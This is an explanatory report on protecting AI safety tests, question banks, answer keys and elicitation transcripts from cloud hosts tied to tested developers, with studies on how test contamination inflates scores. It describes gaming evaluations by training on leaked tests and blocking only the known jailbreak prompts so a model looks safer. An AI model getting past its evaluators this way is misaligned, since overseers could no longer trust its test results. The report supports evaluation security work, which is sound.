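# Keeping AI safety tests secret when the tested developer also runs the tester's cloud

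## Who tests AI models, who hosts the tests, and what must stay secret

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do and how it behaves, to learn whether it could cause or assist serious harm. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties and says they are not a pass/fail test. Companies that build models also run evaluations, but outsiders cannot verify the results, and some tests need national security knowledge that only a state holds. The UK therefore set up its own testing body in November 2023, called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Union and Singapore also have testing bodies.

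These bodies concentrate on frontier models. RUSI (2026), a London defence and security think tank, defines these as general-purpose models at the cutting edge of capability, typically large language models. AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies that build them. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI calls its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

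An evaluator (any body that tests a model) also needs computers. AISI, a government body, built its research platform on the cloud of Amazon, which owns about a seventh of Anthropic. Amazon therefore has a large financial interest in Claude and runs machines that a government uses for research on models like it. The same situation can arise with any host, meaning the company whose machines store the evaluator's data and run its software. A host is a "tied host" if it built the tested model, belongs to the same group as the model's developer, or holds a large stake in that developer. If a tied host could read the stored material and passed it on, the developer could train its next model on the test questions, or prepare its answer to a damaging result before the government had decided whom to tell.

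### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose AISI wants to measure the hacking skill of an unreleased Claude model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes the institute's general procedure, though some details have probably changed since then.

Before the model arrives, staff map how a model might contribute to a harm, which often requires very sensitive information about specific methods and the people who might use them. They then write tasks to match. Some are open-ended questions. Others are capture-the-flag challenges, where the model must break into a target computer system and find a string of text (the "flag") that the test's author hid there. AISI also writes up, reviews and approves the whole experiment in advance, including the scoring rules and a draft of the report with the kind of headline statements it expects to make. It calls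 this preregistration, and does it because time is short: a release may be days or weeks away when the model arrives. As a result, a nearly complete exam and its answer key are in the evaluator's storage before the test begins.

A held-out test set is a set of tasks that an evaluator keeps from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. Keeping the tasks secret guards against contamination, which is the presence of test material, or close variants of it, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can do well by recalling answers. If its training data included a worked solution to a capture-the-flag challenge, a high score on that challenge is weak evidence that it could break into an unfamiliar system. Contamination can also be accidental, because developers gather enormous quantities of training text and may include a test question without noticing.

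"Held-out" questions may also be less secret than the term suggests. A score means little without a comparison, so AISI periodically runs its automated and agent tests on publicly available models to get baselines. A fair comparison requires the same or nearly the same tasks, so the servers of several other companies may already have received the questions by the time the hypothetical Claude test begins.

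The evaluators accessed the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. The evaluator's software sends a prompt to the developer's servers and gets the model's reply back. The evaluator does not get the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. Developers of closed models guard the weights closely, so the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where they ordinarily arrive in readable form.

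AISI asks for more API access than a paying customer gets. It wants a "helpful only" version of the model alongside the version meant for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples that the evaluator supplies. AISI gives sets of questions and answers in the tested subject as an example of fine-tuning material. If the tuning happens on the developer's machines, the answers go there along with the questions, which makes both harder to keep secret. The protection AISI mentions is a non-logging guarantee, a promise by the model's operator not to keep records of what the evaluator sends. A promise not to store prompts and replies after answering is more commonly called zero retention.

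The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, so an evaluator can run the model on machines it owns or rents without sending the developer any test questions. The host of those machines is then the only outside company involved.

Now the model starts work on the challenge. AISI runs its tests with Inspect, a testing framework that it released as open-source software in May 2024. As AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains, Inspect keeps the model apart from the place where the model's commands take effect. A single round goes roughly like this:

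1. Inspect sends the task to the model through the API.
2. The model replies with a command that it wants to run, for example a scan of the target system.
3. Inspect, which stays outside, passes the command into a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains the target.
4. Inspect collects the output and sends it back to the model, which replies with its next command.

The loop repeats until the model finds the flag or runs out of attempts. AISI designed this separation mainly to stop an agent (a model that acts through tools) from damaging other systems, but it also spreads the test material over more than one place. The sandbox contains the target system, with the flag inside it. Inspect records the whole exchange on the evaluator's side. The developer's servers process every prompt, including any output from the sandbox.

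Before the scored run, staff try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, fine-tune the model, give it tools, and look for ways around its safeguards. AISI does this on separate practice tasks, because tuning the method on the scored tasks would inflate the score. An elicitation transcript records these prompts and methods along with the model's replies. In some ways it is more sensitive than the test questions, which an evaluator can replace with some effort if they leak. The transcript reveals the evaluator's reasoning and techniques, and it may also contain working instructions for getting dangerous help out of a model that the public will soon be able to use.

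Software can grade a capture-the-flag task by checking for the flag, but open-ended answers are harder to grade. For these, AISI uses either human experts or a second language model with a rubric, which lists the points that a full or partial answer must contain. It calibrates the automatic graders against human experts' scores. The rubric would be the most useful part of the test to anyone who wanted to cheat. If the grading model is commercial, the question, reply and rubric all leave through a second API, possibly to a different developer from the one under test, and evaluators can easily overlook this when they are focused on the main channel.

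The findings, including the scores, analysis and conclusions, must stay secret until the evaluator chooses to share them. In 2024 AISI planned three depths of testing. Automated tests would take one to two weeks, including the report. Concerning results would lead to manual work, and large jumps in ability would lead to several weeks of probing by experts and sometimes trials with human participants. AISI aims to report back to the developer before release, and the UK government's founding paper says the results may also go to policymakers, regulators, international partners and the public, where appropriate.

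AISI means to share some of its findings with developers, who need to know about a weakness to fix it. It counts feedback on specific attacks among the benefits of outside testing. It wants to share enough for the developer to trust the result and act on it, "without revealing our full testing methodology". In 2024, it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that touch national security. If test material leaked through the cloud host, AISI could no longer choose what to share with the developer or how to share it.

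Evaluators also have to keep developers' secrets, because early access gives them information about unreleased products that rivals would want. AISI divides its staff into groups with named members and need-to-know access, and it gives each main AI company and each pre-release exercise its own code name. These measures limit what a stray email or calendar entry reveals. They would help much less against someone who could open the files, because a transcript often shows whose model is replying.

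### What is public about the evaluators' machines

In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure behind its tests, which it hopes other evaluators will copy in whole or in part. The Playbook divides this infrastructure into five layers. Evaluate is the testing framework. Isolate is the sandboxing, with stricter containment for riskier work. Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, and lets the organisation audit the calls and control their cost. Run is the platform researchers work from, including the machine, data and computing power. Scale provides supercomputer-level capacity for hosting the largest open-weight models.

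Connect and Run matter most here. A layer that handles calls to outside models gives the evaluator a record of who sent what to which company, which would help trace a leak. If that record includes the text of the prompts, it is another copy of the test and needs the same protection as the original. Run holds the researchers' data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) states that the institute built its research and development platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Questions, logs and draft findings are therefore probably stored on Amazon's machines at least much of the time, although the choice of platform does not establish where every file is stored.

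That post describes a search for faults in a separate copy of the platform that held no real data. AISI assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others) and who tried to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. This is a sensible threat to worry about, particularly for an organisation that deliberately runs capable hacking agents. The exercise did not cover threats from the cloud provider, which controls the hardware underneath every virtual machine.

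Other signs point to Amazon as the host. AISI maintains a package that lets Inspect use virtual machines on EC2, Amazon's computer rental service, as sandboxes, so a target system and its hidden flag can be on Amazon hardware too. AISI also offers packages for Kubernetes and Proxmox, which manage containers and virtual machines, and an evaluator can run either on its own hardware. In a July 2026 job advertisement, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, AISI asked for cloud fundamentals and named AWS in brackets. The new engineer might work on identity, the separation of systems, and key management, and might assess third-party services. Key management matters because encrypting stored files protects them from a host only if the host cannot get the keys. But the advertisement describes work AISI wants done, which doesn't show how it holds its keys today.

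Some of the UK's computing power for this work comes from outside commercial clouds. The government's founding paper promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing that includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer at Bristol. According to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*, a single portal now sets up accounts, storage and permissions within seconds once a project has approval. The institute could plausibly use this resource to run open-weight models away from a host with ties to the developer. It is less useful for testing closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, and using a supercomputer does not by itself move a question bank off AWS.

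AISI says it helped the American body, CAISI, and two non-government evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, adopt its open-source sandbox tools for agent tests. CAISI uses these tools in tests it conducts under agreements with developers. The tools run on many kinds of machine, so they don't show who hosts CAISI's tests.

### Who owns what

AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the three largest commercial clouds, and their owners all build AI models. For example, Google develops the Gemini models and runs Google Cloud, so an evaluator that stored its Gemini tests there would be leaving them with the company it was testing.

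Amazon's tie to Anthropic is less direct but worth a lot of money. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google held 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also has notes that would raise its share to 23.6% if it converted them all, though a cap on its holding restricts conversion for now.

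These shares carry no votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share, so neither Amazon nor Google can use a shareholder vote to direct the company. The lack of votes doesn't protect the secrecy of tests, because it doesn't change whether the host has a reason to look at them or a way to do it.

A bad safety result that delayed a Claude model would cost the cloud hosts money in several ways beyond any effect on share prices. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and about $121 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. Sales through cloud marketplaces, where the cloud company keeps a fee, made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, unpublished findings about Claude might well move their price.

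Microsoft develops AI models, provides cloud hosting and owns shares in OpenAI. It also took part in the private sale of Anthropic shares that accompanied the public offering. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that the company received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total and more than it made from Xbox.

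| Host | Cloud | Own models | Ties to other developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AWS | Nova | 14.6% of Anthropic, non-voting |
| Google | Google Cloud | Gemini | 13.4% of Anthropic, non-voting |
| Microsoft | Azure | Microsoft's own models | Shareholder in OpenAI; also an investor in Anthropic |

These ties create conflicting incentives. As a shareholder, Amazon gains when Claude does well in a government test. But Amazon also sells Nova, which competes with Claude, so it could benefit from learning early how strong the next Claude is or how AISI got past Claude's safeguards. A host might therefore be tempted to help the developer or to undercut it, and an evaluator has to protect its files from a host with either motive.

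Anthropic has a similar worry about its own secrets. Its prospectus says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or reduce. It warns that the cloud companies may gain insight into Anthropic's operations and use it to compete. Anthropic knows these companies well, so the warning deserves some weight. But companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, and the only kind of insight this one specifies is into prices and commercial terms, not customers' files. The warning is not evidence that Amazon has looked at AISI's data.

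Switching between the three big cloud providers does not help an evaluator much. Moving from AWS to Google Cloud would replace one Anthropic shareholder (Amazon, with 14.6%) with another (Google, with 13.4%) and put the Gemini tests on Google's own machines. Azure belongs to Microsoft, which has a tie to OpenAI and makes its own models. An evaluator that tests all the leading American models on any of the three will have a host with ties to the developer being tested for at least some of its tests.

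## What a tied host could read, and what the developer sees anyway

Test material can reach a model's developer by two routes. On the API route, the evaluator sends the prompts to the developer's servers. On the hosting route, the company that stores the evaluator's files reads them and either uses them for its own models or passes them to a developer it partly owns. Moving the files to a host with no stake in any AI company would close the hosting route, but each developer would still receive every prompt meant for its model.

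### What every developer sees

Encryption does little to hide test prompts from the developer when the test runs through its API. It protects a prompt from eavesdroppers in transit, but the developer's servers need the prompt in readable form for the model to answer it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that testing through the model owner's API exposes the prompts in plain text. Many of these researchers work at Google, which receives such prompts itself. They also doubt that contracts and no-logging promises are enough, because a prompt could still end up in later training data by accident.

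*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) reports that external assessments are most often "black-box", meaning that the assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. An assessor with a copy of the weights would not have to send its inputs to the developer, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has been given an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

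ARC Prize, which runs a puzzle-solving contest for AI systems, limits leakage by dividing its unpublished tasks into two sets of 120, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes. The "semi-private" tasks have gone out to commercial APIs and so "carry some risk of leakage". The organisers keep the other set fully private and use it for final scoring in the competition. ARC Prize tests frontier models on the semi-private set, and it treats those tasks as exposed even though it requires a zero-retention agreement from every model provider. An evaluator of closed models has the same problem, because a question can no longer be treated as secret once it has been sent to a developer's model.

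The tester does not send the answer key with the questions, but the developer still receives some of the answers. When a model finds the flag in a capture-the-flag challenge, the flag passes through the developer's servers with the rest of the sandbox output. A developer that kept its logs would have a worked solution to every challenge its model solved, but only failed attempts at the others, whose solutions it would want most.

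### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Anyone who wants to learn more than this has to get into the evaluator's own files. Whether a host can do that depends on where the data is unencrypted and who holds the encryption keys.

Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a key. Encryption in storage protects files on a disk, so a thief who takes the disk can't read them. Encryption in transit protects data crossing a network. Encryption in use, which is much harder, protects data in a computer's memory while a program works on it. "Your data is encrypted" can refer to any of the three, and often means only storage and transit.

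Consider one question on its way through a test:

1. The question sits on the host's disk in encrypted form.
2. The evaluator's program, running on a virtual machine in the same cloud, asks for the file. A key unlocks it, and the readable text goes into the machine's memory.
3. The program builds a prompt and sends it to the developer over an encrypted connection. The developer's servers decrypt it and run the model.
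4. The reply comes back over the same connection, and the program opens it.
5. A grading program loads the reply, the correct answer and the rubric together and compares them.

Ordinary software has to read an answer to mark it, so in the last step the most valuable part of the test is readable on the host's machine. Trask and colleagues write that a compute provider can in theory see all the data its computers process. In theory it could also run a different program from the one its customer asked for and return false results, which for a safety test would be worse than a leak.

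In 2021 the EU's data protection board considered how to keep foreign authorities from accessing personal data sent abroad. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the board could not identify an effective technical measure for cases where the recipient needs the data in readable form. The board was concerned about governments rather than cloud companies, but the technical difficulty is the same. The main attempt to solve this problem is the enclave, a part of the computer whose memory the hardware encrypts to stop the machine's own operator from reading it.

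### Who holds the keys

NSA and CISA's *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), guidance from two American security agencies, describes a range of ways to store encryption keys. With host-managed keys, the cloud company creates the keys and encrypts everything automatically. This protects the data if disks are stolen, but not from the host, which has both the encrypted data and the key.

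Customer-managed keys are only a partial answer to that. The customer chooses the type of key, how often to replace it and who may use it, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that the host typically still stores these keys and uses them inside its own key system. A variant called "bring your own key" lets the customer generate the key elsewhere, but the customer then imports it into the host's system. For more money and effort, a customer can rent a dedicated hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that creates and uses keys internally, and administer it alone. NSA and CISA call this kind of service rare and say that mostly large organisations buy it to satisfy regulators.

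The evaluator can also keep its keys outside the cloud, in one of two ways. It can connect its own key system to the host's storage service, so that the host has to ask each time it needs a file unlocked, and the evaluator can log or refuse the request. If the evaluator agrees, though, the cloud service still decrypts the file in the host's memory, as before. Or the evaluator can encrypt files on its own premises, upload only the encrypted versions and never share a key. A host that holds only these versions cannot read them, but searching the documents no longer works either. According to NSA and CISA, this method is incompatible with nearly every cloud service, because almost all of them need decrypted data to work.

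That drawback matters less for files that nobody is processing. Unused questions, old transcripts and finished reports can stay unreadable in the cloud until someone needs them, and the evaluator can then download them and open them elsewhere. This doesn't work for a running test, which has to process its files. Deletion is also slower than it looks. Some storage services "erase" a file by destroying its key, and the agencies note that hosts often guarantee the destruction only after several months.

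### What usage records reveal

A host learns a good deal about its customer from running the service and billing for it, even if it never opens a file. NSA and CISA warn that metadata, such as the labels customers give their keys, often appears in audit trails and sometimes reaches the host. A key labelled with the name of an unreleased model would reveal that the evaluator had it. AISI's habit of using code names would help prevent this.

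In 2025, such records showed Microsoft how a customer was using its cloud. The Guardian had reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. According to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message from Microsoft's president to its employees, the company investigated without opening any of the Israeli defence ministry's content. From its own financial statements, internal documents and emails, it learned about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This supported enough of the reporting for Microsoft to switch off some of the services.

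An evaluator leaves similar traces. Worrying results lead to longer testing, so a host that saw AISI's computing use stay high into a fourth week could guess that the testers had found a problem. It could not be sure, since a technical fault or a second model could produce the same pattern.

If the evaluator reaches models through the host's own catalogue, the host also learns which models the evaluator calls. In January 2025, staff at the FTC, the American competition regulator, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They said that at least one of the cloud companies tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other developers' models, and used the figures to make business decisions.

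### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has written 400 questions, each with an answer and grading rules. It asks 300 of them this year and keeps 100 in reserve. It tests three unreleased models: one built by its host, one by a developer that the host partly owns, and one by an unrelated company. All three get the same 300 questions, which produces 900 replies. The evaluator stores everything in the host's cloud.

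| Secret | Each developer, through its API | Host, if it reads the content | Host, from usage records alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions asked | All 300 | All 300 | Roughly when the test ran and how big it was |
| 100 unused questions | None | All 100, unless the evaluator encrypted them before upload and kept the key | At most the size of a file |
| 400 answers and grading rules | None directly, but worked solutions where its model succeeds | All 400 | Nothing |
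| Elicitation prompts and methods | Those aimed at its own model | Those aimed at all three models | How long the work took |
| Replies | 300, from its own model | All 900 | Volume, and perhaps which models |
| Findings | None | Drafts and final scores for all three | A hint, if testing runs on |

The API column applies only if the evaluator doesn't fine-tune a model on the test's answers or use a tested model as the grader, because either would also send answers out.

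The host already has the 300 questions put to its own model and the model's 300 replies. By reading the evaluator's files, it would also gain the reserve, the complete answer key, the findings and 600 replies from two competitors. The part-owned developer gains nothing from the hosting arrangement unless the host shares information with it. The unrelated developer has the most to lose. It agreed to let a government test an unreleased model, and a rival's computers now hold 300 of that model's replies and a set of methods for getting past its safeguards.

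The FTC notes that developers can spend the money they have committed to their cloud partners on running models for customers and storing prompts. The part-owned developer may well use the host's machines to answer the evaluator's 300 prompts. If so, the host could see those prompts and the replies even if the evaluator keeps its own files elsewhere.

### What each leak would be worth

A developer that trained on the 300 questions could raise its model's score on them. The evaluator can check for this by asking some of the 100 unused questions. If the two sets are equally hard, a much lower score on the unused questions suggests that the model has seen the first set. A developer that trained on all 400 would pass this check, so the unused questions are more useful to a cheating developer than their number suggests. The developer can't see them through the API until the evaluator uses them.

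A developer that knows the prompts can also make its model look safer than it is. Say that 40 of the 300 questions were attacks that got dangerous instructions out of the model. The developer could train the model to refuse those 40 or filter them out, which takes less work than fixing the underlying weakness. On a retest the model would refuse all 40, but a reworded attack would still work. This can happen without any intent to deceive, if an engineer comes across a list of failures and patches them one by one. Testing through the developer's API is enough to make this possible, because the developer receives the prompts and can see which replies went wrong.

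Advance knowledge of the findings is useful to the developer only until the evaluator publishes them, but in the weeks before that it could be more useful than knowing the questions. A developer that knew a bad result was coming could bring its release forward, prepare a rebuttal or talk to ministers before the evaluator did. Through the API, the developer can read its own model's replies and form a view of how the test went, but it cannot see how the evaluator scored them or what the evaluator plans to conclude.

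A host might want information about its rivals for its own use. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. At least one received its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one respondent described engineers placed inside the other company as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. These findings show that some cloud companies want the kind of information an evaluator stores, and that people from both companies meet regularly and could pass it on. They are not evidence that any host looks in customers' files, because all of this information came through the partnerships, much of it with the partner's agreement. Six hundred replies would not teach a new model much and would mainly be useful for showing how strong an unreleased competitor is. The elicitation transcripts would show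 where its safeguards fail.

Developers are supposed to learn some of this, since AISI wants them to repair their safeguards. In the example, the evaluator might hand over 25 of the 40 successful attacks and keep 15 to check the repair. If the model then refuses the 25 but the other 15 still work, the developer has only blocked the prompts it was given. After a leak, the evaluator cannot rely on this check because it does not know which attacks the developer has already seen.

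### The hosts' reply

The cloud companies say access to the tests through hosting is already largely blocked. They point to their internal controls, their contracts with customers, and the harm a breach of trust would do to them.

AWS makes the most detailed case. It says it built many of its core services so that its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data. Its examples include EC2, which AISI can use for sandboxes, and its key management service. Elsewhere, it says, staff get only the access a task needs, for as long as they need it, sensitive operations require more than one person's approval, and logs trace every action to a named person. Separate teams run the access controls and the monitoring. AWS also says its services cannot use a customer's encryption keys without the customer's authorisation, and that the customer can see each authorised use in a log. Its customer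 agreement includes a commitment against unauthorised access.

The examples of services closed to operators do not include S3, the main AWS file store, although the list may be incomplete and S3 customers can encrypt their files. AWS also says that staff sometimes need to get into internal systems that "may store or process customer data", for instance to fix a fault, and that it adds further controls when they do.

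Google Cloud describes a similar system. Its staff have no access to customer data by default. To get it, they need a stated justification, a trusted device and sometimes a colleague's approval. Customers can also review requests and refuse access to certain datasets through a feature called Access Approval. According to a Google Cloud white paper, any access is temporary and should be extremely difficult for one employee to obtain alone.

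These controls protect well against a curious or bribed employee. They protect less well against a decision by the host's leadership, because the host designs the controls, keeps the logs and employs the people who review them, and an evaluator has to take much of that on trust. Microsoft's conduct in the Israeli case is some evidence in the hosts' favour, since the company was under public pressure to find out what was in the files and says it did not open them. But Smith's stated reason is the company's privacy commitments to its customers, which a later management could weigh differently.

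The commercial argument is probably the strongest of the three. Smith says that privacy has business value because customers need to trust the service. A cloud company caught reading a government's safety tests would risk its other government contracts and face questions from banks and hospitals, all for a better score on a few hundred items. A board seems unlikely to approve that. The deterrent is weaker for a manager on a model team who is behind schedule and thinks nobody will find out, so the internal controls have to stop that person.

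### Has a host ever done it?

A limited search of public reports found no case of a cloud company reading an evaluator's data. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders couldn't expect to hear about such a case. A host that secretly read the data would have good reason to keep quiet, and the evaluator might see only a surprisingly good score.

The nearest cases involve individual employees. Mic's *Let this Yahoo hacking case remind you that nothing is truly safe* recalls that in 2010 Google fired an employee who had used internal clearance to get into people's Gmail and chat accounts, allegedly to harass them. ITPro's *Amazon sacks employee over data breach* reports that Amazon fired a worker who leaked customers' email addresses to an outsider. Neither case involved files that a business or government had stored in a cloud, and the Google one is old. But they show that people with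 privileged access sometimes abuse it, including at two of the companies in question.

A former AWS employee stole customer data from the American bank Capital One, but the newsletter Mostly Cloudy found no sign that the thief had used inside knowledge, and blamed a configuration error. In the 2026 exercise on a copy of AISI's own platform, an AI model with an ordinary researcher's access chained five steps together to reach other users' work and data, at a cost of under £150. AISI says its live platform had the same flaws and that it has fixed them. Until then, anyone who got hold of one researcher's account might have been able to read other researchers' tests without any help from Amazon.

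## Controlled experiments on how much a leaked test changes the score

The most direct way to measure the effect of a leak is to train two versions of the same model, put the test into the training text of only one, and compare their scores. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, did this with MATH, a public set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test, including the solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), making them far smaller than commercial models. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so the contaminated models trained on no more text than the clean ones.

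With 10 copies or fewer, models scored about the same as the clean models, which could solve almost none of the problems. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly full marks. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens. One copy is 0.02% of that model's training text, 100 copies are 2%, and 3,162 copies are nearly two-thirds. A developer is unlikely to pick up 100 copies of a secret test by accident, but one that wanted to cheat could easily add them.

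The models had memorised the text without learning the mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording of the problems, or only the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, even after the models had trained on 316 copies of the test.

Scores also don't show the whole effect. The same experiment measured loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the reference solutions token by token. For each number of copies R, the researchers fitted a curve of the form L = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)), where C is the computing power used for training and E(R) is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows without limit. With no copies, the floor was 3.594. Almost all the models trained on one or more copies got below it, and at 316 copies the floor was 0.035. The paper concludes that training on one copy can lower the loss further than an infinite amount of computing on clean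 text. That conclusion assumes that a curve fitted to a few small models holds for any amount of computing, and the models trained on a single copy did not solve more problems despite their lower loss.

Scores depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token. Moving from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but it cut the scores of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. To recite a solution, a model has to pick the memorised token at every step. If it does so 99% of the time, it gets through 100 tokens about 37% of the time and through 400 tokens about 2% of the time. The largest model, after training on 316 copies of the test, lost about 45% of its accuracy on short solutions when the temperature rose to 1, and nearly all of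 it on solutions of 400 tokens. An evaluator that can set the temperature could rerun a test at a higher one for little money, and a very large drop in the score would be a reason to suspect contamination.

The study also found a fault in widely used grading software, which scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70%. That error is bigger than most leak effects in the rest of this section, so a strange score is a reason to check the grader as well as the model.

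Multiple-choice scores rise after far fewer leaked copies than scores on tests with written answers, because the model only has to find the right option a little more probable than the wrong ones. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) leaked questions from seven multiple-choice tests. After four copies of each question, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 67.6% on the leaked questions and 52.1% on similar ones it had never seen. After 144 copies, it scored 95.4% on the leaked questions.

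Larger models gain more from the same leak. When Bordt and colleagues held the training text at 7 billion tokens, four copies of the test added 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in translation. Leaks inflated scores on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, by up to 30 points at 8 billion parameters, 2.5 times the effect at 1 billion. Frontier models are probably much larger, but their developers train them on far more text, which dilutes any leak.

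### The arithmetic of a partial leak

Often only part of a test leaks. If a share f of the items leaks, accuracy on those items rises from p to q, and nothing else changes, then the whole score rises by f(q − p). For example, if 10% of the items leak and accuracy on them rises from 50% to 95%, the score rises by 0.10 × 45 = 4.5 points. An evaluator could easily miss that gain, because a model that gets half the answers right on a 300-question test has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way from the choice of questions alone.

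The size of q − p depends heavily on which items leak. *Hubble* (2025) describes pairs of models, with up to 8 billion parameters, that were trained identically except that one model in each pair also saw test questions, copied between 1 and 256 times. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used these models to simulate 500-question tests in which 30% of the questions had leaked. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, the typical error was 1.8 points when the leaked questions had appeared once, 6.4 points for 16 copies, and 13.1 points for 64 or 256 copies. The error was only 0.5 points when the heavily copied questions were ones the clean model already found easy, but 29.2 points when they were hard. Because only 30% of the questions had leaked, an error of 29.2 points means the score on those questions rose by about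 97 points (29.2 / 0.3), from almost all wrong to almost all right.

Removing the leaked questions does not fully correct such a score, because the remaining test is easier than the original. In the hard-question case, a method that gives less weight to questions the model seems to have memorised still left an error of 22.3 points. Wei and colleagues get better results by also estimating how the model would have done on the leaked questions without the leak. To calibrate the memorisation detector, they propose that developers plant a few test items in the training data and declare them; ten can be enough. This needs the developer's cooperation, so it can help correct for accidental leaks but is not much use against cheating.

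Through the API route, a developer can collect worked solutions only for tasks its model already solved, so training on them is like leaking the easy questions in the simulation. The hosting route can expose the answer key in the evaluator's storage, which also covers the hard questions, where the largest gains are. Similarly, in Kocyigit and colleagues' translation experiment, leaking only the source sentences or only their translations generally inflated scores less than leaking both. A determined developer can narrow the gap between the two routes by paying experts to solve the hard questions, so the answer key mostly saves it time and money.

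### Reworded questions

A developer can train on a leaked test without using its exact questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose the same underlying problem as a test item in different words. They split three public tests in half: MuSR (reasoning about short stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (short programming tasks). They then fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on copies or reworded versions of one half and tested it on the original questions from both halves.

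| Accuracy, % | Before | Exact copies: leaked half | Exact copies: other half | Reworded: leaked half | Reworded: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The MuSR row shows that evaluators who rely on unused questions to expose cheating can miss it. The score on the other half rose almost as much, so that check would have found a gap of 0.6 points and missed a rise of more than 21. The simple formula also fails here because it needs a second term for the items that did not leak: f(q − p) + (1 − f)(r − p), where r is the new accuracy on those items and both groups start at p. For exact copies of MuSR, that gives 0.5 × 21.9 + 0.5 × 21.3 = 21.6 points.

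Whether a gain on unseen questions counts as inflation is debatable, because the model may have become better at reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues checked this with a related test of detective stories. Accuracy there stayed flat, but this doesn't prove much because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that test to begin with. Training on reworded MBPP tasks also raised the score on a separate programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like real learning. The training examples also included reasoning written by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and part of the gain may come from imitating it.

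On ZebraLogic, by contrast, training on reworded puzzles barely raised accuracy, and one combination of changes lowered it by more than 8 points. The researchers tentatively suggest that their rewriting moved the puzzles and the accompanying reasoning too far from the originals. The result is also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that test.

A further experiment tested a leak closer in size to what a developer might pick up by accident. The fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples included four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy on the other 125 questions ended up 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the clean version got worse during training. The number of versions per question is realistic, but variants of a single test made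 up 5% of the data, which is a lot.

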